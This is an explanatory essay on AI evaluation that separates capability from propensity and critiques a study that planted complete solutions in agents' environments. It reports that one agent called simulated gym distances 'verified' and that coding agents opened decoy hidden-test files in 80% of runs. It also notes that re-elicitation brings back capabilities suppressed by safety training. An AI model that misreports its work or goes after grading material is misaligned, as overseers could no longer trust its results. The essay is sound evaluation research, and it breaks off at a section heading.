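# Capability and propensity in AI agents: testing whether a model can use information it does not investigate on its own

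## What it means to be able to do something and to tend to do it

In AI evaluation, a capability is something a system can do under suitable conditions, and a propensity is something it tends to do when nothing makes it do so. A language model may be able to take a useful step and still leave it out of nearly every attempt at a task. An evaluator who only watches those attempts cannot tell whether the model was unable to take the step or just didn't take it.

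In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, the task of messaging those of a user's roommates and friends who had no account with the payment service Venmo. The model worked through a command line. When it asked for the available commands, the list included one called "solution", which according to its documentation "returns the complete solution to this task". The model then listed all the command names in its reasoning, including "solution", noted that it would have to find the contacts, and opened the help page for the phone command. It went on to look into searching contacts and logging in, but never called "solution". On this set of tasks, the documentation appeared on the model's screen in 97.54% of runs, and the model called the command in 0.53%.

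A language model by itself only turns text into text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that sends it a prompt, executes the commands it writes, returns the output and keeps the history. A model running in a scaffold is an agent. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a check for success. The benchmark here, AppWorld, consists of everyday chores in simulated apps. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

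What a test can show depends partly on the scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about a short hypothetical scenario are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do. The agent receives a long stream of mixed material with the important fact unmarked, and it can choose from far more actions than a few answer options. If they are right, asking gpt-oss-120b in a chat window whether it would use a command that returns the answer reveals little about whether it would do so as an agent. An agent may also fail a test it is capable of passing, because the task was ambiguous or the test software was broken (*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, 2026).

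### Capability: success if it tried

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a philosophical view that goes back to the early twentieth century, a person can lift a suitcase when she would lift it if she tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

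Harding and Sharadin devote most of their work to making that precise, using the example of an imaginary Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict proves little, since Kevin may have guessed. A wrong verdict in a dark room also proves little, because bad light doesn't change his expertise. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead if Kevin has memorised these particular vases or is sorting them by how worn they look. The same problems arise with language models. Their success varies with the wording of the prompt, and the test questions may have been in their training data. Harding and Sharadin also give an example of success by coincidence, in which a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34. It gives the right answer without doing any addition.

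Harding and Sharadin's definition handles these cases together. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling method and so on), it reliably succeeds at X over many instances of trying. "Trying" means only that the model's output is best explained as directed at X, and they take no stand on whether models have a will. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when something that matters to X changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when "+" becomes "plus". The model with orders to say 57 fails this test because it still says 57 when 23 becomes 24.

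To measure a capability, an evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and scores the rest. In the AppWorld case, if the capability is using the "solution" command, the evaluator excludes the runs in which the agent never called it, rather than counting them as failures. More than 99% of the runs therefore contain no direct evidence about that capability. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of occasions, as it does here, so an evaluator has to find conditions that produce more attempts.

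Elicitation means changing a model's prompts, tools or training to bring out its best performance. On Harding and Sharadin's account, putting a few solved examples in the prompt mainly gets the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to write out intermediate steps makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting it. Safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt certain tasks. For example, it makes a model produce hate speech far less often, but a suitable prompt or a little further training can bring the hate speech back, which suggests that the underlying capability survived.

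### How much help may the prompt contain?

An evaluator who may choose the conditions could write the answer into the prompt. Harding and Sharadin anticipate this and reply that a model that repeats what the user has just told it is not attempting the task. Their test supports this reply, because if the evaluator changes the task but leaves the pasted answer in place, a model that was copying won't respond to the change as a model solving the task would.

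Less blatant help is harder to judge, because whether it goes too far depends on the ability the evaluator has named. One evaluator might tell the AppWorld agent to look around before starting. Another might ask, just after the command list appears, whether anything in it bears on the task. A third might order the agent to run "solution" and do what it says. If the ability is working out whom to message, the order ruins the test, because the command works that out for the agent. If the ability is carrying out a ready-made solution, the order is harmless, because it only gets the agent to make the attempt. If the ability is picking the useful entry out of a list, the order makes the choice for the agent, while the question about relevance leaves the choice to the agent. But if the ability is picking out the useful entry *when nobody has asked*, even the question helps, because it prompts the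 agent to look for one.

A workable rule is that evaluators may get a model to attempt a task but may not perform any step that belongs to the ability being tested. This requires them to define the ability narrowly before they start, and many disputes about what a model "can" do probably arise because they haven't.

Another solution is to report several numbers. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, breaks tasks into steps and defines three measures of a model's capability on a step, depending on how the evaluator handles the earlier steps it relies on. "Natural" capability is the probability of success when the evaluator supplies none of those prerequisites, "intrinsic" capability is the probability when the evaluator supplies them correctly, and "resilience" is the probability when the evaluator supplies false ones. For the AppWorld agent,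 the natural figure for using a solution would include every time the agent passed over the command, while the intrinsic figure would cover only what the agent does once it has the solution. Both figures are legitimate, but it is misleading to quote either one as *the* capability.

Retraining the model is the most drastic form of help. Harding and Sharadin consider a retrained model to be, strictly speaking, a new model, but they accept that if retraining brings out a skill with very little computation, the old model probably had it already. They suggest measuring how hard a skill is to elicit by the amount of computation needed. This makes help a matter of degree, which seems right.

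One old objection to the conditional analysis remains. If safety training ensured that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to call it able. Critics raised the human version of this case in the 1960s. A known repair requires that some action be practically available to the agent and that trying this action would bring about the result. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that performs the action. What a model is able to do then depends partly on what it is likely to do. This dependence is limited because the definition requires only one set of conditions in which the agent succeeds, so an agent that almost never calls "solution" unprompted but does so on request still counts as able. Kearl and Wallace, in a paper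 for the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, argue that even the best recent conditional accounts face counterexamples and take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. That may be a serious complaint in metaphysics, but it matters little for testing agents, because the basic action is typing a command and nobody doubts that agents can do that.

### Propensity: how often, under which conditions

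A propensity needs its conditions stated. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark that hands models simulated dangerous tools, defines propensity as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions "if empowered", and the if-clause is an essential part of the definition. In general the quantity is

$$\text{propensity}(X; C) = P(\text{the system does } X \mid C),$$

where $C$ lists everything that might matter: the model, scaffold, tools, prompt and kind of task. The 0.53% belongs to gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, in one particular scaffold, on AppWorld. Change the prompt and the result is the value of a different propensity. It is not a better estimate of the old one.

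Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stock examples of dispositions are fragility, the tendency to break when struck, and solubility, the tendency to dissolve in water. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss the view that an ability is a disposition to do something when trying to do it, and find that this view inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also class both capabilities and propensities as dispositional, and criticize evaluators for confusing both with observed performance. The phrase "able but not disposed" is therefore convenient but imprecise, because capabilities and propensities differ in what triggers them. A sugar cube in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve in water,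 even though it never dissolves there because the cupboard is dry.

Evaluators estimate capability and propensity differently because the two depend on conditions in different ways. To show that a model can do something, an evaluator only has to find some conditions under which it does, so they try many and keep the best result. Propensity is what the model typically does under one particular set of conditions, and the best result doesn't measure that. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reviews the field's methods and finds that benchmarks often fail both to establish true upper bounds on capability and to predict behaviour in deployment. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

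It also follows that a single success can establish a capability but never a propensity, since even the most impressive success is compatible with a propensity of 1% or 99%. A success can establish a capability only if it wasn't luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by setting a minimum probability of success, above which a task counts as within a model's stable capability and below which a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Luck is a greater concern for some tasks than for others. One correct answer to a three-option question is almost no evidence of capability, whereas a long working program would not be produced by chance.

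Suppose an agent calls a command in 0.53% of runs, independently each time. An evaluator has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one call in ten runs and about a 93% chance in 500, so whether the evaluator ever sees the agent succeed depends heavily on the number of runs. Ten runs without a call show with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 26%, but they don't show whether the agent is able to call the command.

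### Too little, too much and the ideal band

A rate describes behaviour in one setting. Psychologists usually want something that carries over to new settings, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out to provide this for AI. They start from item response theory, the statistics of exam design, in which the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

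$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply performance changes from failure to success as ability increases. The curve only rises, so greater ability never lowers the chance of success.

With propensities, more can hurt. Take one of their examples, a choice between \$10 for certain, \$30 with a probability of 50% and \$500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are \$10, \$15 and \$5. A system that is too averse to risk takes the \$10 and a reckless one gambles on the \$500, so only a system somewhere in between chooses best. Each item thus has an "ideal band" of propensity, from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$, and the model multiplies two logistic curves, hence "bi-logistic":

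$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

The first curve pulls the probability towards zero when $\theta$ is too low, and the second does so when it is too high. With $r$ for half the width of the band, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set $a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$, which makes narrow bands steeper, and $A = \sigma(a'r)^{-2}$, which makes the peak exactly 1. For a band from −2 to 4 with $a = 1$, the formula gives a success probability of 1 in the middle, about 0.52 at either edge and about 0.06 two units outside. A wider band means that $\theta$ can vary more before failure becomes likely. If a red pot holds \$100 and a blue one \$101, even the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, a system could prefer red quite strongly and still choose correctly.

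If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1, leaving the ordinary capability formula. Mathematically, a capability is therefore the special case of a propensity that can never be too high.

The experiments covered twelve models and four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. The questions were deliberately easy, so that lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer. Graded prompts pushed each model from one extreme of a propensity to the other, and the estimated $\theta$ mostly tracked the prompted level, with correlations of 0.9 or more in most cases and a few clear failures.

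The researchers then tested prediction, which matters most here, by training classifiers to forecast whether a model would answer a given question correctly. One version used ratings of what the question demands in 18 capabilities, and another added ratings of what it demands in propensities. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding ratings for the propensity to answer overconfidently raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, the propensity ratings added nothing detectable when the classifier had already trained on questions from the same benchmark, but they raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks new to the classifier, with an improvement for ten of the twelve models.

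These gains are small, though the one on unfamiliar benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0068). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that capabilities and propensities together predict better than either does separately. Their results tables compare the combination only with capabilities alone, so they support half of that claim. None of the models acted as agents. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks with many actions, which sounds plausible, but they leave testing this to future work.

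### Noticing what nobody pointed out

The behaviour missing from the AppWorld run does not fit well into the division between capability and propensity. Engländer and colleagues call it environmental curiosity and define it in two ways. In their abstract and introduction, they define it as the "capability to recognize and investigate" observations that are unexpected but relevant. In their methods section, they define it as "the tendency to investigate relevant observations", which leaves out recognising them. Elsewhere they write that training produces a "latent capability" which a scaffold can amplify, and that agents can use the solutions but lack an "innate trigger" to look into them.

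The two readings make different claims, even if the wording was only a slip. The claim that agents lack the *capability* covers all suitable conditions, so a low rate under one prompt cannot establish it. It would be refuted by one scaffold in which the same agent reliably picks up on such things without having them pointed out. On this reading, a prompt that raises the rate elicits a capability the agent already had. The claim that agents lack the *tendency* is much weaker. It covers only the conditions tested, where the low rate is itself the finding, and a better prompt creates new conditions with their own rate. It therefore implies nothing about other scaffolds or about what the model might do with encouragement.

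The conditional analysis has trouble settling which reading is right because it depends on what happens when someone tries. Suppose Kevin reliably spots forgeries when asked, but dines beside an obvious fake at a friend's house and says nothing about it. The natural way to test whether he can notice forgeries unasked is to see whether he succeeds when he tries, but telling him to try is asking him. He could resolve to stay alert in general, and an agent's standing instructions can contain something similar. That is perhaps the nearest thing to a fair test, but it still measures noticing while on the lookout, which is somewhat different from noticing unprompted.

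The bi-logistic model doesn't always distinguish propensity from capability either. Curiosity in general probably has an ideal range, since an agent that investigated every file it came across might never finish its work. But when the agent has a correct and complete solution to investigate, more curiosity can hardly hurt. The upper limit then has no effect and the propensity curve coincides with the capability curve, so an evaluator can't tell from the shape of the results which one they are measuring.

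Psychometricians have so far left the question open. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that extends the method to 28 propensities. It leaves out curiosity for now and recommends studying it in agents. It adds that a trait proposed for the battery "may end up being a capability instead".

Splitting the longer definition in two offers a compromise. Recognising that something is relevant looks like a capability, and investigating it once recognised looks like a propensity. A low rate of investigation could come from either. Kevin may have kept eating because he never noticed that the vase was fake, in which case it makes no sense to ask how often he chooses to speak up about fakes. He may also have noticed and said nothing, which would not suggest any problem with his ability to recognise one.

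## From seeing information to acting on it: the stages and how they are counted

An agent can fail to benefit from a useful file at several stages. It may never run a command that lists the file. The file's name may appear in the output without the agent noticing it, or the agent may notice it and continue with its own plan. The agent may also read the file but carry out its instructions incorrectly. These failures have different remedies, so evaluators need to know how far the agent got.

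Five stages cover most cases. Information is *present* if the environment contains it, and *displayed* if a command's output shows the agent that it exists. The agent has *acknowledged* the information if its written reasoning mentions it, *opened* it if the agent reads, runs or queries it, and *used it successfully* if the agent then uses it to complete the task. Engländer and colleagues call display "discovery" and opening "interaction", and they had a second language model look for acknowledgement in the agents' reasoning. The order isn't strict, since an agent can open a file without first writing about it.

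*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some tasks in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, accidentally leave the answer, word for word, in the agent's environment. A pass on such a task doesn't show whether the agent did the work or found the answer. If the agent fails, it may never have looked in the right place, or it may have looked there and moved on.

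Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tracked evidence through nearly the same stages in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the failure. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and acted on it in 7. In one of the 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because the sample contains only failures, it excludes runs where an agent used the evidence to correct its mistake and the run succeeded, so 7 out of 68 is not an estimate of how often agents act on what they see. The language model Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers do not yet have figures on how well its annotations agree with human ones.

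### Putting the solution in the agent's path

Solution injection lets the evaluator control the first stage. Engländer and colleagues took existing benchmarks and added a complete solution to each task's environment. Following the solution had to guarantee success, and the agent had to be able to find it through its own actions. The method needs little extra material when a benchmark already includes solutions. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), every task in the current version of Terminal-Bench has an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.

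Engländer and colleagues used three benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench, in its first version, has 80 command-line tasks such as manipulating files, administering a system and processing data. The researchers put an executable file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory.
- SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks in which the agent repairs real problems that users reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The solution was again a `solution.sh` in the working directory.
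- AppWorld is the source of the Venmo example. The researchers added the "solution" command and its help text themselves, and they used the validation tasks because only those come with solutions.

The AppWorld set is small. AppWorld's paper lists 60 validation tasks, but *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) found 57 in the released version. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) explains that AppWorld's designers wrote the tasks in groups of three, with similar instructions for different simulated users. The 57 tasks therefore probably amount to 19 distinct situations.

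Display also means something different on each benchmark. On AppWorld, the agent sees a sentence saying that the command returns the complete solution. On the other two, it may see only a file name in a directory listing, which leaves open what the script solves. Engländer and colleagues tested whether the name was the obstacle, and a more informative name evidently doesn't help. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a file called `SOLUTION.sh` in 8.4% of runs and with `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a plain `README.md` did about as well as `solution.sh`, at 37.5% against 37.1%.

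They also made the solution harder to access. On Terminal-Bench, splitting it across two files left the interaction rate at 38.3%. Encrypting it and leaving a hint with decryption instructions cut the rate to 19.6%. Hiding it among 50 incorrect variants, with a checksum to identify the right one, cut the rate to 24.6%. The agent completed 37.9% of its runs with the encrypted version, compared with 44.5% when there was no solution. Perhaps the encryption distracted it from the task. The main experiments use the plain file.

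Some of the difference between benchmarks may come from their prompts. On AppWorld, the researchers tell the agent to call up the help page before attempting the task, which almost guarantees discovery. On Terminal-Bench, they tell it to explore its environment and add that "you must investigate every file you discovered" before proceeding. An agent that lists `solution.sh` but doesn't open it is therefore disobeying an instruction, so the interaction rate on Terminal-Bench doesn't measure what agents do when nothing directs them to look. The SWE-Bench prompt has no such instruction. It suggests a sequence of steps for fixing the problem, starting with the relevant code, and opening a stray script isn't one of them.

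The main comparison covers gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Command A Reasoning from Engländer's employer, Cohere. Command A Reasoning had extra training on tasks resembling those in Terminal-Bench. All three models ran in Terminus, a scaffold whose only tool is a command shell. Each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 800 runs on Terminal-Bench, 5,000 on SWE-Bench Verified and 570 on AppWorld.

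### Counting over ten attempts

With ten attempts per task, an evaluator can ask how often the agent opens the solution and also whether it ever does. One formula answers both. It comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who used it to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Engländer and colleagues apply it to two further events and call the results discovery@k and interaction@k:

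$$\text{event@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts at a task and $c$ is the number in which the event (a success, a discovery or an interaction) occurred. The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts the picks in which no attempt contains the event. Their ratio is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ all lack the event, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one contains it.

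Suppose an agent opens the solution in 4 of its 10 attempts at a task. For $k=1$, the formula gives $1 - 6/10 = 0.40$. For $k=3$, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 20 of them contain only attempts without an interaction, so the result is $1 - 20/120 \approx 0.83$. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler calculation, $1 - (1 - 0.40)^3 \approx 0.78$, is biased and gives results that are too low on average. The 40% is itself an estimate, and because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

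Two values of $k$ matter most. At $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, and since every task has the same number of attempts, interaction@1 is the share of all runs with an interaction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which made ten runs at each of 500 tasks, also describes pass@1 as an estimate pooled over repeated runs, and criticises the common practice of reporting it from a single run. At $k=10$, with ten attempts, a task contributes 1 if any attempt had an interaction and 0 otherwise, so interaction@10 is the share of tasks on which the agent opened the solution at least once.

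For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, interaction@1 is 37.1% and interaction@10 is 82.5%. The model did not open the solution in most runs, but it did so at least once in ten attempts on 66 of the 80 tasks. The higher figure is the better measure of whether the model *can* open the file unaided, and the lower one of whether it tends to. If the chance were 37.1% on every task, the model would open the solution at least once in ten attempts on about 99% of them, so it must be much less likely to look on some tasks than on others.

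### What counts as opening

Engländer and colleagues detect interactions by searching the agent's commands for the name of the injected solution, such as "solution.sh" or "cli solution". This method can overcount or undercount. It counts an agent as having interacted if the agent deletes `solution.sh`, checks its size or writes its own script under that name. It doesn't count an agent that sees the whole solution without typing its name, by printing every file in the directory with `cat *` or reading them all with a short program. Printing everything at once is a natural way to follow an instruction to investigate every file, so the Terminal-Bench rates could well be too low. On AppWorld, the agent can hardly get the solution without typing the command, so the count is probably close to exact.

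Text matching can produce many false positives. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build agents, the developers scanned the records of seven tasks for leaked answers and got 348 hits. People read the hits in context and found no real leaks. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they had made up. A similar error rate is unlikely here, because the developers deliberately set that scan to flag too much and "solution.sh" is a far more distinctive string.

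Logging reads directly also misses some of them. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded which files teams of coding agents read through their dedicated file tools, but not what they read through the shell, so the counts are lower bounds. In 244 of the runs, the researchers kept the hidden tests used for grading out of the agents' reach and left a decoy file of the same name in their place. No prompt asked the agents to look for the tests, but an agent opened the decoy in 80% of these runs.

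In Engländer and colleagues' main comparison, by contrast, no model opened the solution in much more than half of its runs. The model here, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, is newer than theirs. Part of the difference also comes from counting, because each run here had eight agents and one was enough for the run to count. If the eight had acted independently, a rate of about 18% per agent would have produced the 80%. They talked to each other, so the true individual rate is uncertain. Programmers also routinely look for tests, whereas few expect to find a script that already solves their task. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any general claim that agents don't investigate files unless someone mentions them.

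Researchers also disagree about what interactions are evidence of. Engländer and colleagues treat interaction@k as a measure of environmental curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions from what they observe, choose actions for what they expect to learn, and retain the improvement. By that standard, even a perfect interaction rate would be little evidence of curiosity, because an agent that opened every file out of habit would achieve one. They still cite Engländer and colleagues' study to support their view that current agents fail to act on what they find. The disagreement is about the label and does not change the counts.

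### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives the main results in per cent. Pass@1 appears first without the injected solution and then with it. The last column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1, calculated from the published tables.

| Benchmark and model | pass@1 without | pass@1 with | discovery@1 | interaction@1 | interaction@10 | Interactions per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
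| **Terminal-Bench** | | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.5 | 55.9 | 81.2 | 37.1 | 82.5 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.6 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 80.0 | 63 |
| Command A, fine-tuned | 28.0 | 45.1 | 79.7 | 50.3 | 92.9 | 63 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** | | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.9 | 46.9 | 98.2 | 17.4 | 67.4 | 18 |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 11 |
| Command A, fine-tuned | – | 42.2 | 93.9 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 16 |
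| **AppWorld** | | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.5 | 43.1 | 97.5 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Command A, fine-tuned | 34.7 | 34.5 | 90.8 | 6.3 | 41.5 | 7 |

On every benchmark, every model discovered the solution more often than it interacted with it. The gap is widest on AppWorld, where the percentages for gpt-oss-120b correspond to 556 runs with a discovery and 3 with an interaction, out of 570. Its interaction@10 of 5.3% is 3 tasks out of 57, so the three interactions were on different tasks.

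The pass rates are the only evidence in these experiments about the final stage, successful use, and they are rough. Engländer and colleagues remark that the improvements correlate with the interaction rate. The largest gain for gpt-oss-120b, 11.4 points, is on Terminal-Bench, where it interacts most. But it gains more on AppWorld (2.6 points) than on SWE-Bench (1.0), even though it interacts less on AppWorld. Its three interactions in 570 AppWorld runs can add at most about half a point, so the other two points must come from something else, most likely chance. A difference of about two points between conditions therefore means very little on a set of this size.

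Opening the solution also doesn't guarantee success. The fine-tuned Command A model opened it in 50.3% of its Terminal-Bench runs but passed only 45.1%, so at least a tenth of the runs in which it opened the solution failed. On SWE-Bench, if gpt-oss-120b had passed whenever it opened the solution and otherwise succeeded at its usual rate, its pass@1 would have been about 55% instead of 46.9%. Some of the counted interactions may have only mentioned the file name, and some may have come in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Agents probably didn't open the file mostly after finishing the work, because the median interaction on SWE-Bench fell within the first quarter of the run. An evaluator has to give agents the solution directly to measure how well they use it.

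### Interactions out of which runs?

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 297 runs, which is 37.1% of all 800 runs and 45.7% of the 650 runs with a discovery. The all-run rate is the relevant one for estimating how often the agent would benefit from information left in its environment. The conditional rate comes closer to measuring whether agents investigate what they see, since an agent can't decide to open a file it doesn't know about.

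The choice of which runs to count can change a comparison considerably. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacts about three times as often as GLM-4.7 across all runs, but only about 1.6 times as often across runs with a discovery. Much of the gap across all runs is because GLM-4.7 came across the file in only about half its runs.

The choice of denominator also affects the study's headline result. Engländer and colleagues write in their abstract that agents discover the solutions on Terminal-Bench in 79–81% of runs and interact with them "in only 37-50% of cases". The second range is a share of all runs, not just those in which the agent discovered the solution. They conclude that even agents with the best settings ignore discovered solutions in the majority of trials. On this benchmark, that is true only of gpt-oss-120b, which did not interact with the solution in 54% of the runs in which it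 discovered it. Dividing the published averages shows that GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A each interacted with the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they discovered it.

The 63% figures were calculated from the published tables, and Engländer and colleagues don't report them. The division assumes that every interaction took place in a run with a discovery, which is reasonable because opening the file normally puts it on the agent's screen. They do publish conditional rates for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench at three levels of reasoning, and the same division reproduces all three. Their conclusion may refer only to gpt-oss-120b, the model whose reasoning level they varied. If it refers to agents in general, it is too strong for Terminal-Bench, although it easily fits SWE-Bench and AppWorld.

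Conditional rates also have a weakness, because the runs with a discovery are not a random selection. An agent that lists the contents of its directory may be exploring more thoroughly than usual in that run, and so may be more likely to open what it finds. If so, GLM-4.7's 11% on SWE-Bench overstates how often the model would open the file if the file's name appeared in every run. AppWorld largely avoids this problem because nearly every run there includes a discovery, so both rates are almost the same, and both are very low.

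## Did the agent overlook the information or decline it?

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the "solution" command in 556 runs and called it in only 3. There are at least four possible explanations for the other 553. The agent may not have registered the command. It may have registered the command but not seen that it was relevant to the task. It may have suspected a trap. Or it may have known what the command offered and declined to use it, because doing so looked like cheating or because it preferred to do the work itself.

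The right response to a low interaction rate depends on its cause. Overlooking a useful file is a weakness developers would want to fix, but they may want an agent to decline an answer key, especially in a test.

An evaluator could try three changes, and the explanations predict different responses to them:

| Why the agent doesn't open the solution | Told that the file is relevant | Told that it may use anything it finds | Given more time to reason |
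|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't register the file | Opens it far more often | Little change | More often, if it goes back over the output |
| It saw no relevance | Opens it far more often | Little change | More often |
| It suspected a trap | Depends on whether it trusts whoever tells it | Small increase at most | No change, or less often |
| It thought using the file improper | Little change | Opens it far more often | Could go either way |
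| It preferred its own work | Little change | Little change | Could go either way |

Telling the agent "You may use `solution.sh`" grants permission but also draws attention to the file, so an agent that had overlooked it would start opening it too. To avoid this, the test has to grant permission in general terms, without naming the file. It is also hard to tell whether an agent overlooked the file or saw it as irrelevant, since both explanations predict nearly the same responses. Mentioning the file without comment might distinguish them, because that should help an agent that had missed the file and do little for one that had seen no use for it.

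### What the agents wrote

Engländer and colleagues tackled the question by examining the agents' written reasoning. They took the runs in which an agent discovered the solution but never interacted with it, and used GLM-4.7 as a judge. For each point at which the solution appeared on the screen, including repeat appearances, they gave the judge the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns. The judge had to put each run into exactly one of five categories and supply a short quotation or summary as evidence:

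1. The reasoning never mentions the solution.
2. The reasoning mentions it, but the agent makes no plan to investigate.
3. The agent reasons that the solution might be untrustworthy and avoids it.
4. The agent acknowledges the solution but states that it prefers to solve the task independently.
5. The agent plans to investigate but never does.

The results, in per cent of the runs judged, were as follows.

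| Category | gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7, AppWorld | GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 | 75.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Mentioned, no action | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Suspected a trap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Preferred own approach | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
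| Planned, not done | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The published discovery and interaction rates imply that the judge classified about 8,100 runs. It found no suspicion in any. Stated preference for the agent's own approach peaked at 4.9%, or about 17 runs. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents don't see the solution as a trap and "simply do not register it as relevant".

In their discussion section, they go further and write that the reasoning in these runs "does not mention the discovered solution at all". That is nearly true of SWE-Bench, and of GLM-4.7 on AppWorld. It is wrong for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, where the agent acknowledges the solution without acting on it in 44.6% of the runs, and only half contain no mention. The same paragraph ends with the claim that agents "habitually decide to ignore" the information, which is a different diagnosis because an agent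 can only decide to ignore something it has noticed.

A mention doesn't prove much either. In the Venmo run, which Engländer and colleagues give as an example of acknowledgement without action, "solution" appears only in a copied list of command names. It is hard to say whether the agent registered the command in any useful sense. The category probably mixes such copying with cases where the agent noticed the file and saw no use for it, so the table doesn't show how many runs fit each explanation.

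None of the five categories covers an agent that thinks using the solution would be cheating. The judge would presumably have classed an agent that stated this objection as preferring its own approach, so the 4.9% would include any such cases.

The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen classifications by hand and found the evidence correct in all of them, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. If they sampled uniformly from all the runs, about 40 of the 50 came from SWE-Bench, where nearly every run falls into one category, and only three or four came from Terminal-Bench, where the classification is hardest.

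The three-turn window is a more serious weakness than the small number of checks. On SWE-Bench, when agents that had only a command shell opened the solution, they typically did so around the fifteenth step. If the file first appears in an early directory listing, as seems likely, agents often return to it long after the window has ended. An agent that considered the file and rejected it that late, without listing the directory again, would count as never having mentioned it.

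### Reasons an agent may not write down

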